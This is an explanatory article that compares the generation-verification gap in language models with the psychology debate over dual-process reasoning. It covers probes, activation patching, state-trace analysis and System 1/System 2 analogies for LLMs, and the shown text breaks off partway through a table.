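# Is the split between generating and verifying a real structure in language models?

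## What generating and verifying mean in a language model

A language model is a program that continues text, and people use it both to answer questions and to check answers. They can ask it "What is the capital of France?", or propose an answer and ask "Is Paris the capital of France?" Several research groups have observed that models often judge answers more accurately than they produce them, and *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) uses these two questions to introduce the pattern. Yet the model handles both questions with the same weights, which are the numbers set during training.

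A model acts as a *generator* when someone asks it to produce an answer and as a *verifier* when someone asks it to judge a given one. Some papers call the verifier a "validator" or "discriminator". Conflicting results from the two roles could come from the difficulty of the tasks, the way the model reads out what it has stored, or a real division inside the model.

### From text to prediction

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary coming next, picks one, appends it to the input and runs again. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens* that each run uses only the weights and the text so far. Apart from the randomness of picking tokens, the two questions about Paris can therefore get different results only because their wording differs. The important difference is that the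 verifying question already contains the answer.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token, together with what came before it, as a long list of numbers called the *hidden state*. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), each layer adds its results to that list instead of replacing it, so earlier results can remain available to later layers. Inside a layer, components called attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and other components transform the information at each position.

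A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's hidden states. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probes have recovered the correct answers to questions that the model itself answered falsely. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under an instruction to deceive, and broke the hidden states into features, which are directions that tend to stand for one concept. Only about 12% of the features that the probe weighted most were also among those to which the model's own "True" or "False" output was most sensitive. Removing sixteen features from this overlap flipped 13% of the model's verdicts,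 compared with 6% for sixteen features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for sixteen random ones.

Finding out what a model uses therefore takes an intervention, usually *activation patching*. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter copies the hidden state at one layer and position from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run. If the output changes to "Paris", that state was enough to change the answer. The technique is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Researchers use it to find *circuits*, subsets of a model's components and connections that together produce its behaviour on some task. Barez and colleagues warn that such an analysis can find one real pathway and miss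 others that do the same job.

### Measuring the gap

The *generation-verification gap* is how much better a model judges answers than it produces them, measured on the same questions. It is negative when the model produces answers better than it judges them.

Raw percentages are a poor measure of the gap between generating and verifying. A model with no information about a certain basketball game will almost never produce the correct final score, but it can judge whether a proposed score is right half the time by guessing at random. This creates a gap of nearly 50 points even though the model has no knowledge that would help it recognise the correct score.

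Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting what a lazy judge would earn. Let α be the share of proposed answers that are wrong. The verifier's score is then

V = (1 − α) × (rate of accepting right answers) + α × (rate of rejecting wrong answers).

A judge that always gives the more likely verdict scores α or 1 − α, whichever is larger. The corrected score is V minus that amount. If nine in ten proposals are right, a judge that accepts everything scores 0.9 and has a corrected score of 0.

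The correction matters a good deal in practice. Davidson and colleagues tested six commercial models on stock-index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, with half of the proposed answers wrong. The first three columns of figures below are theirs, and the last two are calculated from their results.

| Model | Producing | Judging | Raw gap | Judging minus 0.5 | Judging, rescaled so that guessing is 0 and perfection is 1 |
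|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.34 |

GPT 5.4 Nano has the largest raw gap, and its judging is worse than chance. It also declined many of the generating questions but none of the verifying ones. On the corrected score, a perfect verifier gets only 0.5 while a perfect generator gets 1, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. Dividing the verifying score by 0.5 puts the two on the same scale, and the gap then nearly disappears for the other five models.

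Guessing can explain that. Suppose a model has a share k of the facts, judges those perfectly and guesses on the rest. Its judging score will be k + (1 − k)/2. For GPT 5.4, k is 0.45, which gives a predicted score of 0.725. The measured score is 0.73. The averages alone therefore give no reason to think that these models recognise facts they cannot produce.

Individual cases can differ from the average, however. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Its judging score, the average of the last two rates, was 0.84, while the guessing account predicts 0.75. That leaves a gap of 9 points, much smaller than the raw gap of 34 points between judging and producing. Davidson and colleagues also found in their training experiments that judging accuracy was well above chance while producing accuracy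 was still near zero.

The result also depends on which wrong answers the experimenter offers. As Davidson and colleagues point out, "The capital of France is Banana" is far easier to reject than "The capital of France is London".

In mathematics, too, a higher score for judging than for writing calls for caution. The benchmark *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions step by step, and all three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. They therefore did better than a judge that approved every step, whose score would equal the share of correct steps. But on a solution with only 30% of its steps right, a judge that rejected every step would score 70%, far above the 30% for writing, without reading the mathematics.

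Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, avoid the guessing problem by defining the gap differently. They have a model write many answers to each question (128 in their experiments), keep the answers that the same model judges favourably, and measure how much accuracy rises. A model that guesses when judging doesn't raise accuracy, so its gap is zero. On school and competition mathematics, several small models, including Llama-2 7B, had gaps of zero or below under nearly every way of asking them to judge. This definition can give a different result from that of Davidson and colleagues, because a model may reject an experimenter's wrong answers and still approve its own wrong ones.

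### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

Researchers have used the term "gap" between generating and verifying for rather different things, and Davidson and colleagues separate three of them. A *factual* gap concerns questions with a right answer, such as the capital of France, where one can in principle trace a model's success to particular sentences in its training data. A *computational* gap arises where finding a solution takes a search, as with a Sudoku puzzle that takes an hour to fill in and seconds to check. An *aesthetic* gap arises when a reader recognises Shakespeare's brilliance but cannot write like him. Language models can likewise rate a stronger model's text above their own without being able to match it, but there is no objective score for such preferences.

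The computational case has the best theory behind it, though Davidson and colleagues overstate it when they write that for many problems generating is "provably harder" than checking. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It had no public answer in late November 2026 (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). Most computer scientists believe that some problems are harder to solve than to check.

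That theory does not apply to recalling that Paris is the capital of France, which involves no search through possible solutions, so a gap between generating and verifying facts needs another explanation. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because a verdict is a choice between two tokens, while an answer is a sequence drawn from the whole vocabulary, with a chance of error at every step. This is plausible for long answers but seems weaker for one-word answers.

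### Three readings of the gap

On the *task asymmetry reading*, the gap exists because checking is easier than producing, whoever does it. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that in a chain of deduction, a generator must discover a whole sequence of steps from the premises to the conclusion, while a verifier only has to check that each proposed step is valid.

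The *two readouts reading* holds that a model has one store of information, and that generating and verifying use it in different ways, with different results. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a toy example in which a model always outputs the first of two options, and so is often wrong, yet the score it gives the second option determines the right answer exactly. Looking only at the model's top choice would miss this information.

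The *separate machinery reading* is that some components inside the model generate and others verify. The best kind of evidence for it comes from switching components off. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) found that disabling as few as three attention heads could stop a model trained for a single task from verifying its answers, although the paper does not claim to have found the full circuit.

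Even a large gap between generating and verifying is not, by itself, evidence of separate machinery. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. They scored each proposed route by how much training had raised its probability. The model ranked a correct route above an incorrect one in 99.3% of test pairs but never generated a correct route. The scores came from the same probabilities that the model uses to generate. For example, raising a correct route's probability from one in a billion to ten in a billion would be enough to rank it first, but would make no practical difference to what the model writes.

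The readings do make different predictions about other experiments:

| Reading | Training | Intervening on components | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task asymmetry | Verifying reaches a given level first; the gap is small where checking means redoing the work | Damage to shared components hurts both abilities, and producing fails first | Answers that a model cannot recognise are mostly ones it cannot produce |
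| Two readouts | A change to a stored fact moves both abilities; practice with one form of question mainly helps that form | Patching the stored fact changes answer and verdict together; patching close to the output can change one alone | A wrong entry in the store makes the model both give a false answer and accept it |
| Separate machinery | Practice at one task leaves the other where it was | Disabling some components stops only verifying; disabling others stops only generating | The two kinds of mistake coincide no more often than the difficulty of the questions explains |

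These readings can be true together. The task asymmetry reading is about tasks and the other two are about models, so a model might well have separate components for two tasks that also differ in difficulty. Separateness is also a matter of degree, because any two prompts will engage somewhat different components, but every prompt uses the same final step from hidden state to probabilities.

The evidence from errors is weaker than it looks in the table. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT 5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash, which share no components, and found that the two made the same wrong judgments 1.3 to 3.3 times as often as they would if their mistakes were independent. Hard questions and similar training data are probably enough to produce that overlap. So if a model fails at generating and verifying on the same questions, that is only weak evidence against the view that it uses separate machinery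 for each.

A two-part description of a model is predictive when it can be used to predict which change will affect one ability and not the other. Psychologists have used the same logic to argue for two systems in the human mind. Saying that a model contains a "recogniser" and a "recaller" because it judges better than it produces makes no such prediction, since the same description would fit a model that produces better than it judges, or one that does both equally well. By contrast, a claim that three particular attention heads do the checking could turn out false, because it implies that removing them would reduce verdicts to chance and leave answers as good as before. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, sets a similar standard for circuits: patching the proposed part should restore the behaviour, removing it should destroy the behaviour, and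 the effect should carry over to new examples.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to meet that standard. The researchers trained three sizes of the model Qwen2.5 on mathematics, either only to solve problems or only to judge their own solutions, then tested how well they judged another model's solutions. In the smallest model, training to solve raised judging accuracy by 0.4 points, while training to judge raised it by 16.7. At all three sizes, the models trained to judge solved problems about as well as those trained to solve. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to verify improves generating, but learning to generate does not improve verifying.

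Separate machinery would suggest that practice at solving or judging doesn't help with the other, while a shared store would suggest that each helps somewhat with the other. One could explain afterwards that judging a solution involves reworking the problem, and so gives practice at solving it. But the pattern also changes with model size. Practice at solving made judging 4.6 points worse in the middle version and 4.4 points better in the largest, nearly as much as the 5.0 points gained from practice at judging itself. None of the three readings, as they stand, predicts this change.

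## How psychologists tested for two systems of reasoning

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether human reasoning relies on one kind of process or two. In *dual-process theories*, there are two, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and deliberate. Supporters and critics of these theories saw people perform differently under two conditions and wanted to know whether two mechanisms were responsible. Anyone who compares a language model's answers with its verdicts faces much the same problem. The psychologists mostly had to work from behaviour, so they had to think hard about what a difference in behaviour can prove.

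### Two types of thinking

The standard example is a puzzle about a bat and a ball. Together they cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* reports that the most common answer is 10 cents. One addition shows that this is wrong, since a 10-cent ball means a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. According to the dual-process account, people think of "10 cents" at once because $1.10 splits easily into a dollar and ten cents, and most never check it.

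Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment with Amos Tversky, placed intuition between automatic perception and deliberate reasoning. Their first joint article showed that even researchers trained in statistics ignored familiar statistical principles when they judged intuitively.

Psychologists disagree about how the two kinds of thinking interact. In Steven Sloman's 1996 theory, both work on a problem at the same time and may reach conflicting answers. Sloman took a person's ability to believe two contradictory answers at once as a sign of two systems. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) rejects that requirement and defends a "default-interventionist" theory, in which a fast Type 1 process supplies a default answer and a slower Type 2 process may intervene. This theory maps poorly onto a generator followed by a verifier, because Type 2 thinking can also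 generate answers. In the bat-and-ball problem, it has to reject 10 cents and produce the correct answer, 5 cents.

The theory became harder to test as it grew. In 1999 Stanovich introduced the labels "System 1" and "System 2" to bring together about a dozen theories, and by 2004 his list had reached 23. Each theory had its own pair of opposites, such as automatic and controlled or associative and rule-based. Evans (2008) found the descriptions remarkably consistent across theories. Readers therefore came to expect that a fast process would also be unconscious, effortless and prone to error.

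Evans and Stanovich dropped the word "systems" because Type 1 covers many unrelated things, including emotional reactions, conditioned responses and well-practised skills. They also cut the definition down to a few features. One relates to working memory, the limited capacity for holding and manipulating information in mind.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Runs by itself once something triggers it; does not require working memory | Requires working memory; lets a person reason about imagined situations without confusing them with real ones |
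| Common but not essential | Fast, unconscious, many processes at once, biased answers | Slow, conscious, one step at a time, correct answers |

The review *Metareasoning* (2025) still uses the reduced definition. It defines the two types by working memory, autonomy and hypothetical thinking, and lists the other features as correlates.

### The evidence for two types

Much of the evidence comes from studies of *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In three experiments that Evans, Barston and Pollard published in 1983, people judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The premises show only that some cigarettes are not addictive, so the argument is invalid, but 71% of participants accepted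 arguments of this kind.

| Share accepting the argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Both logic and belief clearly affect the answers. Evans and Stanovich accept that this shows only two influences, which a single process could combine. They rely instead on experiments designed to weaken Type 2 thinking. When people had to answer quickly or remember something else while reasoning, their logical accuracy fell and their belief bias rose. If the pressure had only made people guess, their belief bias should have fallen too.

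That rules out guessing, but not a single process that uses simpler methods when it has fewer resources, which is what critics of dual-process theory predict.

Evans and Stanovich have stronger evidence from research on individual differences. In the Wason selection task, a person sees four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose the cards that could disprove the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The answer is A and 7, but only about one person in ten chooses it. Most choose A alone, or A and 3, apparently because the rule mentions them. People who score higher on ability tests do better. If those tests measure Type 2 thinking, this advantage should disappear when intuition can supply the correct answer, and it largely does in certain realistic versions of the task. The theory therefore does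 more than label good and bad answers, because it predicted when an effect would be absent.

Brain imaging seems less decisive. Evans and Stanovich report that different areas are active when people answer from logic and when they answer from belief, and that regions of the right prefrontal cortex are involved in overriding belief. But any two ways of solving a problem presumably differ somewhere in the brain, so we can't tell from these differences how many kinds of process there are.

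### What the critics asked for

Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul asked in 2009 what evidence would justify the claim that people have two systems of reasoning. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, summarise Keren and Schul's objections: speed, effort and the other supposed differences between the systems are matters of degree, they do not consistently occur together, and nobody has shown that either system can operate independently of the other.

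Kruglanski and Gigerenzer made the second point with arithmetic. Six yes-or-no features can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways. If the features came in two fixed sets, only two of the 64 combinations would occur, and no one had tested whether that was true.

Evans and Stanovich reply that no dual-process theorist ever claimed perfect alignment, and that hardly any theory in psychology could meet that standard. They add that people can apply Type 2 thinking with more or less care, and that this difference of degree occurs within one type. The demand for independence suits Sloman's version better than theirs, in which Type 2 thinking usually starts from an answer that Type 1 has supplied.

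Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also proposed an alternative in which all judgments come from rules of the form "if these cues are present, then make this judgment", and people can apply the same rule intuitively or deliberately. Their intuitive example is that people see a shaded dot on a page as hollow if the shading is at the top and as bulging if it is at the bottom, because the visual system interprets shading as if there were a single light source overhead. This process is fast and unconscious, but it follows a rule. Their deliberate example is predicting tennis matches by choosing the player whose name one recognises. In 128 men's singles matches at Wimbledon, this worked at least as well as the official rankings. People may rely on recognition without thinking about it, or adopt it as a strategy.

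In Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's account, people select a rule in two steps for both kinds of judgment. The task and the person's memory first limit the options. The choice among them then depends on the person's mental capacity at that moment and on how well each rule seems to suit the situation. People with little capacity to spare can use only easy rules, which explains the effects of time pressure and memory load without a second type of process.

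Evans and Stanovich answer that anything a computer can model follows rules in some sense, so describing both types of reasoning as rule-based doesn't show whether there are two mechanisms. This is right, but their own term "Type 1" may have a similar problem, since it may be broad enough to cover every process that isn't Type 2. Kruglanski's commentary, *Only One?* (2013), argues that the default-interventionist theory closely resembles the single-process theory it opposes.

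In 2018, David Melnikoff and John Bargh took the alignment problem further, arguing that no one had shown that consciousness, efficiency, intention and control correlate in a way that would form two clusters. A skilled typist, for example, finds keys quickly and with little effort but starts on purpose and can stop at will. Pennycook and colleagues, including Evans, Stanovich and De Neys, replied that the theory doesn't need the clusters and could rest on a single dichotomy.

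In their rejoinder, *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh quote recent papers in which the defenders themselves describe Type 1 thinking as fast, autonomous and unconscious, all in one sentence. They also argue that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else gives no predictions, and so no theory.

The second point is too strong, because "Type 2 thinking requires working memory" does predict by itself that a memory load will disrupt Type 2 thinking and leave Type 1 thinking intact. But to test this, researchers need another way to tell which answers came from Type 2 thinking. If they identify those answers by whether a memory load disrupts them, the prediction can't fail. For a long time, many researchers treated the correct answer as the sign of Type 2 thinking and the tempting wrong answer as the sign of Type 1.

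### Correct answers that come quickly

Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested that assumption in *Fast Logic?* (2017) by asking people to answer each problem twice. In the procedure, as described in *Adieu Bias*, participants first memorize the positions of four dots in a three-by-three grid. They hold the pattern in memory while answering a reasoning problem under a strict time limit, which was three seconds for one kind of problem. They then pick out the dot pattern and answer the same problem again, this time with a chance to think. The time limit and the memory task are meant to keep Type 2 thinking out of the first answer, though they can't guarantee it.

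If correct answers depend on deliberation, people who end up right should usually start with the tempting wrong answer and then correct it. A simple ratio measures how often this happens:

share already correct = (right both times) ÷ (right both times + wrong first, then right).

As *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* summarises the research, the vast majority of people who answered analytically after rethinking had already given that answer the first time. The default-interventionist theory in its traditional form implies that few would have done so. Time pressure and memory load made such first answers only slightly less frequent.

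Evans and Stanovich had allowed that Type 1 thinking can produce correct answers, so the result doesn't contradict their definition, but it removes the usual method of telling the two types apart. What people do when answering fast is also less clear than the ratio suggests. *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* examines problems in which, for example, a group contains 995 people of one profession and five of another, and a description of one member fits the stereotype of the rarer profession. Some people who give the statistically correct answer seem to be responding to irrelevant numbers or to how extreme the figures look, so a quick correct answer doesn't necessarily come from understanding the probabilities.

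De Neys argued in 2021 that no available evidence could settle whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree, and that settling it would teach psychologists little about how thinking works. Dewey agreed only in part. She wrote in a commentary that the dispute is intractable as long as the two camps argue about defining properties, but becomes testable if each camp specifies the algorithms it has in mind. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* (2023), De Neys kept the distinction between fast and slow thinking but gave up the idea that only deliberation can produce some correct answers. He proposed that several intuitions compete, and that people start to deliberate when the competition leaves them uncertain enough. The paper drew 34 commentaries.

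Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, did roughly what Dewey recommended. They had 128 people choose between two stocks 60 times, using forecasts from four experts whose past accuracy they were shown. They told 67 participants to decide quickly and intuitively, and 61 to take their time and reflect. Their single-process model is a small network with a node for each expert and each stock. A favourable forecast links an expert to a stock positively, an unfavourable one links them negatively, and more accurate experts have more influence. Activation passes back and forth between the nodes until the network settles, and the more active stock is the model's choice. The number of cycles before it settles predicts how long a person will take to decide, and the difference in activation between the stocks predicts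 how confident the person will be.

The instructions worked. Reflective participants took 9.2 seconds on average, against 5.6 for the intuitive group, and made the statistically best choice 91% of the time, against 87%. The network matched 95% of the reflective group's choices and 91% of the intuitive group's, but it should have fitted the reflective group worse if reflection brought in a different, step-by-step process. People in both groups also decided faster when one stock was clearly better, although there were always four experts to consider. Someone who added up the forecasts one at a time would take about as long whatever the forecasts were.

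This is good evidence against the claim that telling people to deliberate makes them switch to step-by-step calculation, but weaker evidence against two types of process in general. All the information was on the screen, so participants needed little working memory, and Forst and Glöckner say that their results are not evidence against the existence of a qualitatively different kind of process.

### What a dissociation can show

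Most of the experiments so far test for a *dissociation*, a result in which a change affects one ability and not another. Suppose a memory load lowers scores on a hard task from 80% to 60% but leaves scores on an easy task at 95%. This is a single dissociation, and one shared resource can explain it, because the load uses up some of the resource and the easy task needs very little.

A double dissociation adds a second change that harms the easy task but not the hard one. For example, it might lower scores on the easy task from 95% to 75% while scores on the hard task stay at 80%. Difficulty can't explain both results, because a change that left too little of the resource for the easy task should have harmed the hard task too. Researchers have used the same reasoning to argue for two processes in memory.

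Clean cases like this are rare, however. Usually one change affects the first task *more* and another affects the second task *more*, and a single variable can easily produce that pattern. For example, people can be asked for an *inductive* judgment of an argument, which is whether the conclusion is plausible given the premises, or a *deductive* judgment, which is whether it must be true given them. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* explains that dual-process theorists expect both judgments to use both types of thinking, with more intuition in induction and more analysis in deduction.

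Now suppose that there is really only one process. Each argument strikes people as having a certain strength, which varies randomly around an average with a standard deviation of 1. They call the conclusion plausible if the strength is above 0.8, and call it necessarily true if the strength is above 2.3. With invented averages for four kinds of argument, the normal distribution gives these results:

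| Argument | Average strength | Judged plausible | Judged necessarily true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid, unbelievable | 0 | 21% | 1% |
| Invalid, believable | 1.3 | 69% | 16% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 2.6 | 96% | 62% |
| Valid, believable | 3.1 | 99% | 79% |

Making the conclusion believable raises inductive judgments by about 26 points on average and deductive ones by 16. Making the argument valid raises them by about 53 and 62 points, respectively. Belief matters more for induction and logic more for deduction, as dual-process theory predicts, yet the whole table comes from a single number. The two judgments respond differently because their thresholds differ. For instance, once nearly everyone finds an argument plausible, making it stronger can hardly raise the inductive figure but can still raise the deductive one.

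*State-trace analysis* is a way to detect this. The researcher draws a graph with one judgment on each axis and one point for each condition. If one variable drives both judgments, and neither judgment falls as the variable rises, the points lie on a single line that can bend but never slopes downward. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (2025) notes that the method needs no further assumption about how the variable translates into answers. According to *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments*, if several processes are involved, the points are very likely to "break the line".

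The four points in the table pass the test because both columns increase from each row to the next. Suppose instead that people had judged the valid, unbelievable arguments plausible 50% of the time and necessarily true 40% of the time. Inductive judgments would then be 19 points lower than for the invalid, believable arguments, and deductive judgments would be 24 points higher. A single strength can't be both lower and higher, so explaining the results would take at least two variables. With real data, researchers also need a statistical test to decide whether such a reversal is more than noise.

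### One variable for induction and deduction

Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, ran a more general version of this test on real judgments. They defined a large set of models with one or two underlying dimensions and various arrangements of thresholds. They then used *signed difference analysis*, a relative of state-trace analysis, to work out which combinations of rises and falls are impossible under each model, and looked for those combinations in the data.

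They examined a published experiment, a database of earlier studies and a new experiment of their own. Every two-dimensional model that ruled out at least one pattern of rises and falls failed. The only testable model that fitted all three data sets had one dimension of argument strength and separate thresholds for induction and deduction, the same structure as the invented example. Some more flexible two-process models might still be true, but this kind of data can't support a model that allows every pattern.

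*The dimensionality of reasoning* (Hayes, Stephens and colleagues, 2018) then used state-trace analysis in three experiments that varied memory load and decision time and measured working memory. The experiments found several of the traditional dissociations. Believability affected induction more than deduction, validity affected deduction more than induction, and people with less working memory were less sensitive to logic and more sensitive to belief. But one underlying dimension was enough to explain the results of all three experiments. *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (Stephens, Matzke and Hayes, 2019) similarly concluded that much of the support for dual processes in the wider reasoning literature depends on strong assumptions and disappears under more realistic ones.

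This successful single-process model resembles the "two readouts" interpretation of language models. In both, two tasks turn the same internal quantity into answers in different ways. A generator and a verifier could likewise respond differently to the same change in training or prompting even if they use all the same components.

### What would count as evidence for two processes

The dispute suggests several requirements for anyone who claims to have found two processes, in people or in a model. They should predict which change will affect which ability, and identify each process by something other than the result they hope to explain. Psychologists who treated correct answers as the product of deliberation did not meet the second requirement. Both abilities also need room to rise and fall, since a verifier that is already right 98% of the time can't improve much. Finally, the two-process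 account should explain the results better than a one-process model that is specific enough to be proved wrong.

Even a clear break in the line of a state-trace plot would not show that there are separate mechanisms. Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014) demonstrated this in *State-trace analysis* with a simple recurrent network, a small neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time. Changing only its learning rate produced points on more than one line, although most psychologists would call the network a single system. This can happen because the plot reflects how many variables affect performance, and one mechanism can have several.

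In the training experiment by Chen and colleagues, practice at solving problems made the middle-sized model worse at judging. If the practice also improved solving, as one would expect, the two abilities moved in opposite directions, and a single variable such as general skill can't explain both changes. But practice could have made the model more likely to approve solutions in general, without changing any component that checks them. To establish that solving and judging rely on separate components, researchers would have to intervene on the components themselves. This is practical in a language model, though psychologists can seldom do it with people.

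## Language models described as fast and slow thinkers

AI researchers borrowed the terms "System 1" and "System 2" while psychologists were still arguing about whether people have two systems. In the usual analogy, System 1 is the answer a language model gives immediately, and System 2 is the *chain of thought*, the intermediate text it writes before its final answer.

How much a model writes before it answers is separate from whether it produces an answer or judges one, and the best-known experiments vary only how much it writes. The slow system is easy to mistake for a verifier because, in psychology, System 2 can "monitor, evaluate, and sometimes override" System 1, in the words of *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026).

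### How the labels arrived

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives a short history of this idea. Booch and colleagues argued in 2021 that human-level AI would need both fast pattern matching and deliberate reasoning. Bengio proposed that deep learning mostly does the work of System 1, and that System 2 would need an architecture built for step-by-step processing.

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) compares the single pass through the layers that produces each token to System 1, because the pass is automatic and the model has no separate short-term memory in which to re-examine an assumption or try another solution. However, the model can use the text it has already written as a notepad. On this account, a chain of thought is a series of System 1 steps that together resemble System 2.

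According to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Augment AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), dozens of studies have used dual-process theories as a guide to improving AI. Other papers use them to reinterpret existing results, as *Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (2025) does with the limits of reasoning models.

Roitman even reverses the labels, calling models such as GPT-4 "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write one token at a time, and reserving "System 1" for models that return a decision in one or a few passes, such as spam classifiers. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore count a one-word reply from ChatGPT as a System 1 response, while for Roitman it comes from a System 2 machine. Both accounts contrast one pass through the network with many, and that contrast can be tested.

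### Trick questions

The bat-and-ball puzzle belongs to the *cognitive reflection test*, a set of problems with a tempting wrong answer. The original problems were probably in the models' training data, so Hagendorff and colleagues used 150 new ones of three types:

- **Prices.** A potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more. The camera costs $0.20, but $0.40 is tempting.
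- **Rates.** If 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours, 4 people need 7 hours for 4 jackets, but 4 hours is tempting.
- **Doubling.** If a colony of bats doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days, the cave is half full after 59 days, but 30 is tempting.

They gave the problems to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and gave each of 455 people a few of them. The last column below is the remainder.

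| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| The same model, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| ChatGPT-4, told to give only the shortest answer | 88% | 10% | 2% |

The earliest and smallest models rarely gave the tempting answer, because they mostly failed to understand the problem. The largest GPT-3 models gave it more often than people did. ChatGPT then largely avoided it and wrote out its reasoning in most replies.

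Hagendorff and colleagues noticed this link after their first experiment and tested it in a second. If the written steps explain the improvement, adding them should raise GPT-3's accuracy and removing them should lower ChatGPT's. Adding them did raise accuracy, although the instruction also suggested a method, and many of the tempting errors were replaced by other errors. Removing them had much less effect. ChatGPT-3.5 had written out its reasoning in 97% of its replies, yet its accuracy did not change significantly when the reasoning was removed. ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell by about seven percentage points.

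Hagendorff and colleagues concluded that the ChatGPT models have "well-developed intuitions", a possibility they had allowed for from the start. They supported it by giving GPT-3 worked examples before each problem. Its accuracy rose from 2% to 92% after two examples of the rate problems, from 12% to 92% after seven of the doubling problems, and from 0% to about 78% after thirty of the price problems. Each type has a short rule that a single pass can evidently apply: repeat the stated time for rate problems, subtract one day for doubling problems, and, for price problems, take the price difference from the total and halve the rest.

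The researchers also wrote 50 non-arithmetic questions with a false premise, such as one that places Barcelona's Sagrada Familia in Madrid and asks who designed it. They counted a reply as accepting the premise only if the model stated the relevant fact correctly when asked separately. GPT-3 accepted the premise in 72% of the questions, so it often failed to use a fact it could state. ChatGPT-4 corrected the premise in 88% of them without a chain of thought.

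These results undermine most of the claim that a single pass is the intuitive system. If "intuitive" just means "in a single pass", the claim is true by definition and can't be used to predict errors. If it means "prone to the errors that people make when they answer by intuition", ChatGPT-4 is a counterexample. Bago and De Neys surprised psychologists with a similar finding, that many people who solve such problems have the right answer from the start. A single pass runs through many layers, so a model can do several steps of calculation before it produces the first token. A single pass seems better described as a limit on computation than as a style of thought.

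### Training a model towards each style

Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, trained models to favour either intuitive (System 1) or deliberate (System 2) answers. An expert chose ten mental shortcuts, such as following the crowd, and wrote a question for each with both kinds of answer. GPT-4o expanded these into 2,000 questions, and the expert reviewed and modified about 20% of the responses. For a question about whether a fasting diet works, for instance, the System 1 answer cites the celebrities who follow it, while the System 2 answer discusses scientific evidence. The System 2 answers were originally much longer, so the researchers used GPT-4o to bring the average lengths to 82 and 84 tokens.

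They then trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on these pairs using DPO and SimPO, two methods that make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The table gives accuracy for Llama with DPO on seven of the ten benchmarks.

| Benchmark | System 1 version | Original model | System 2 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 77.0% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
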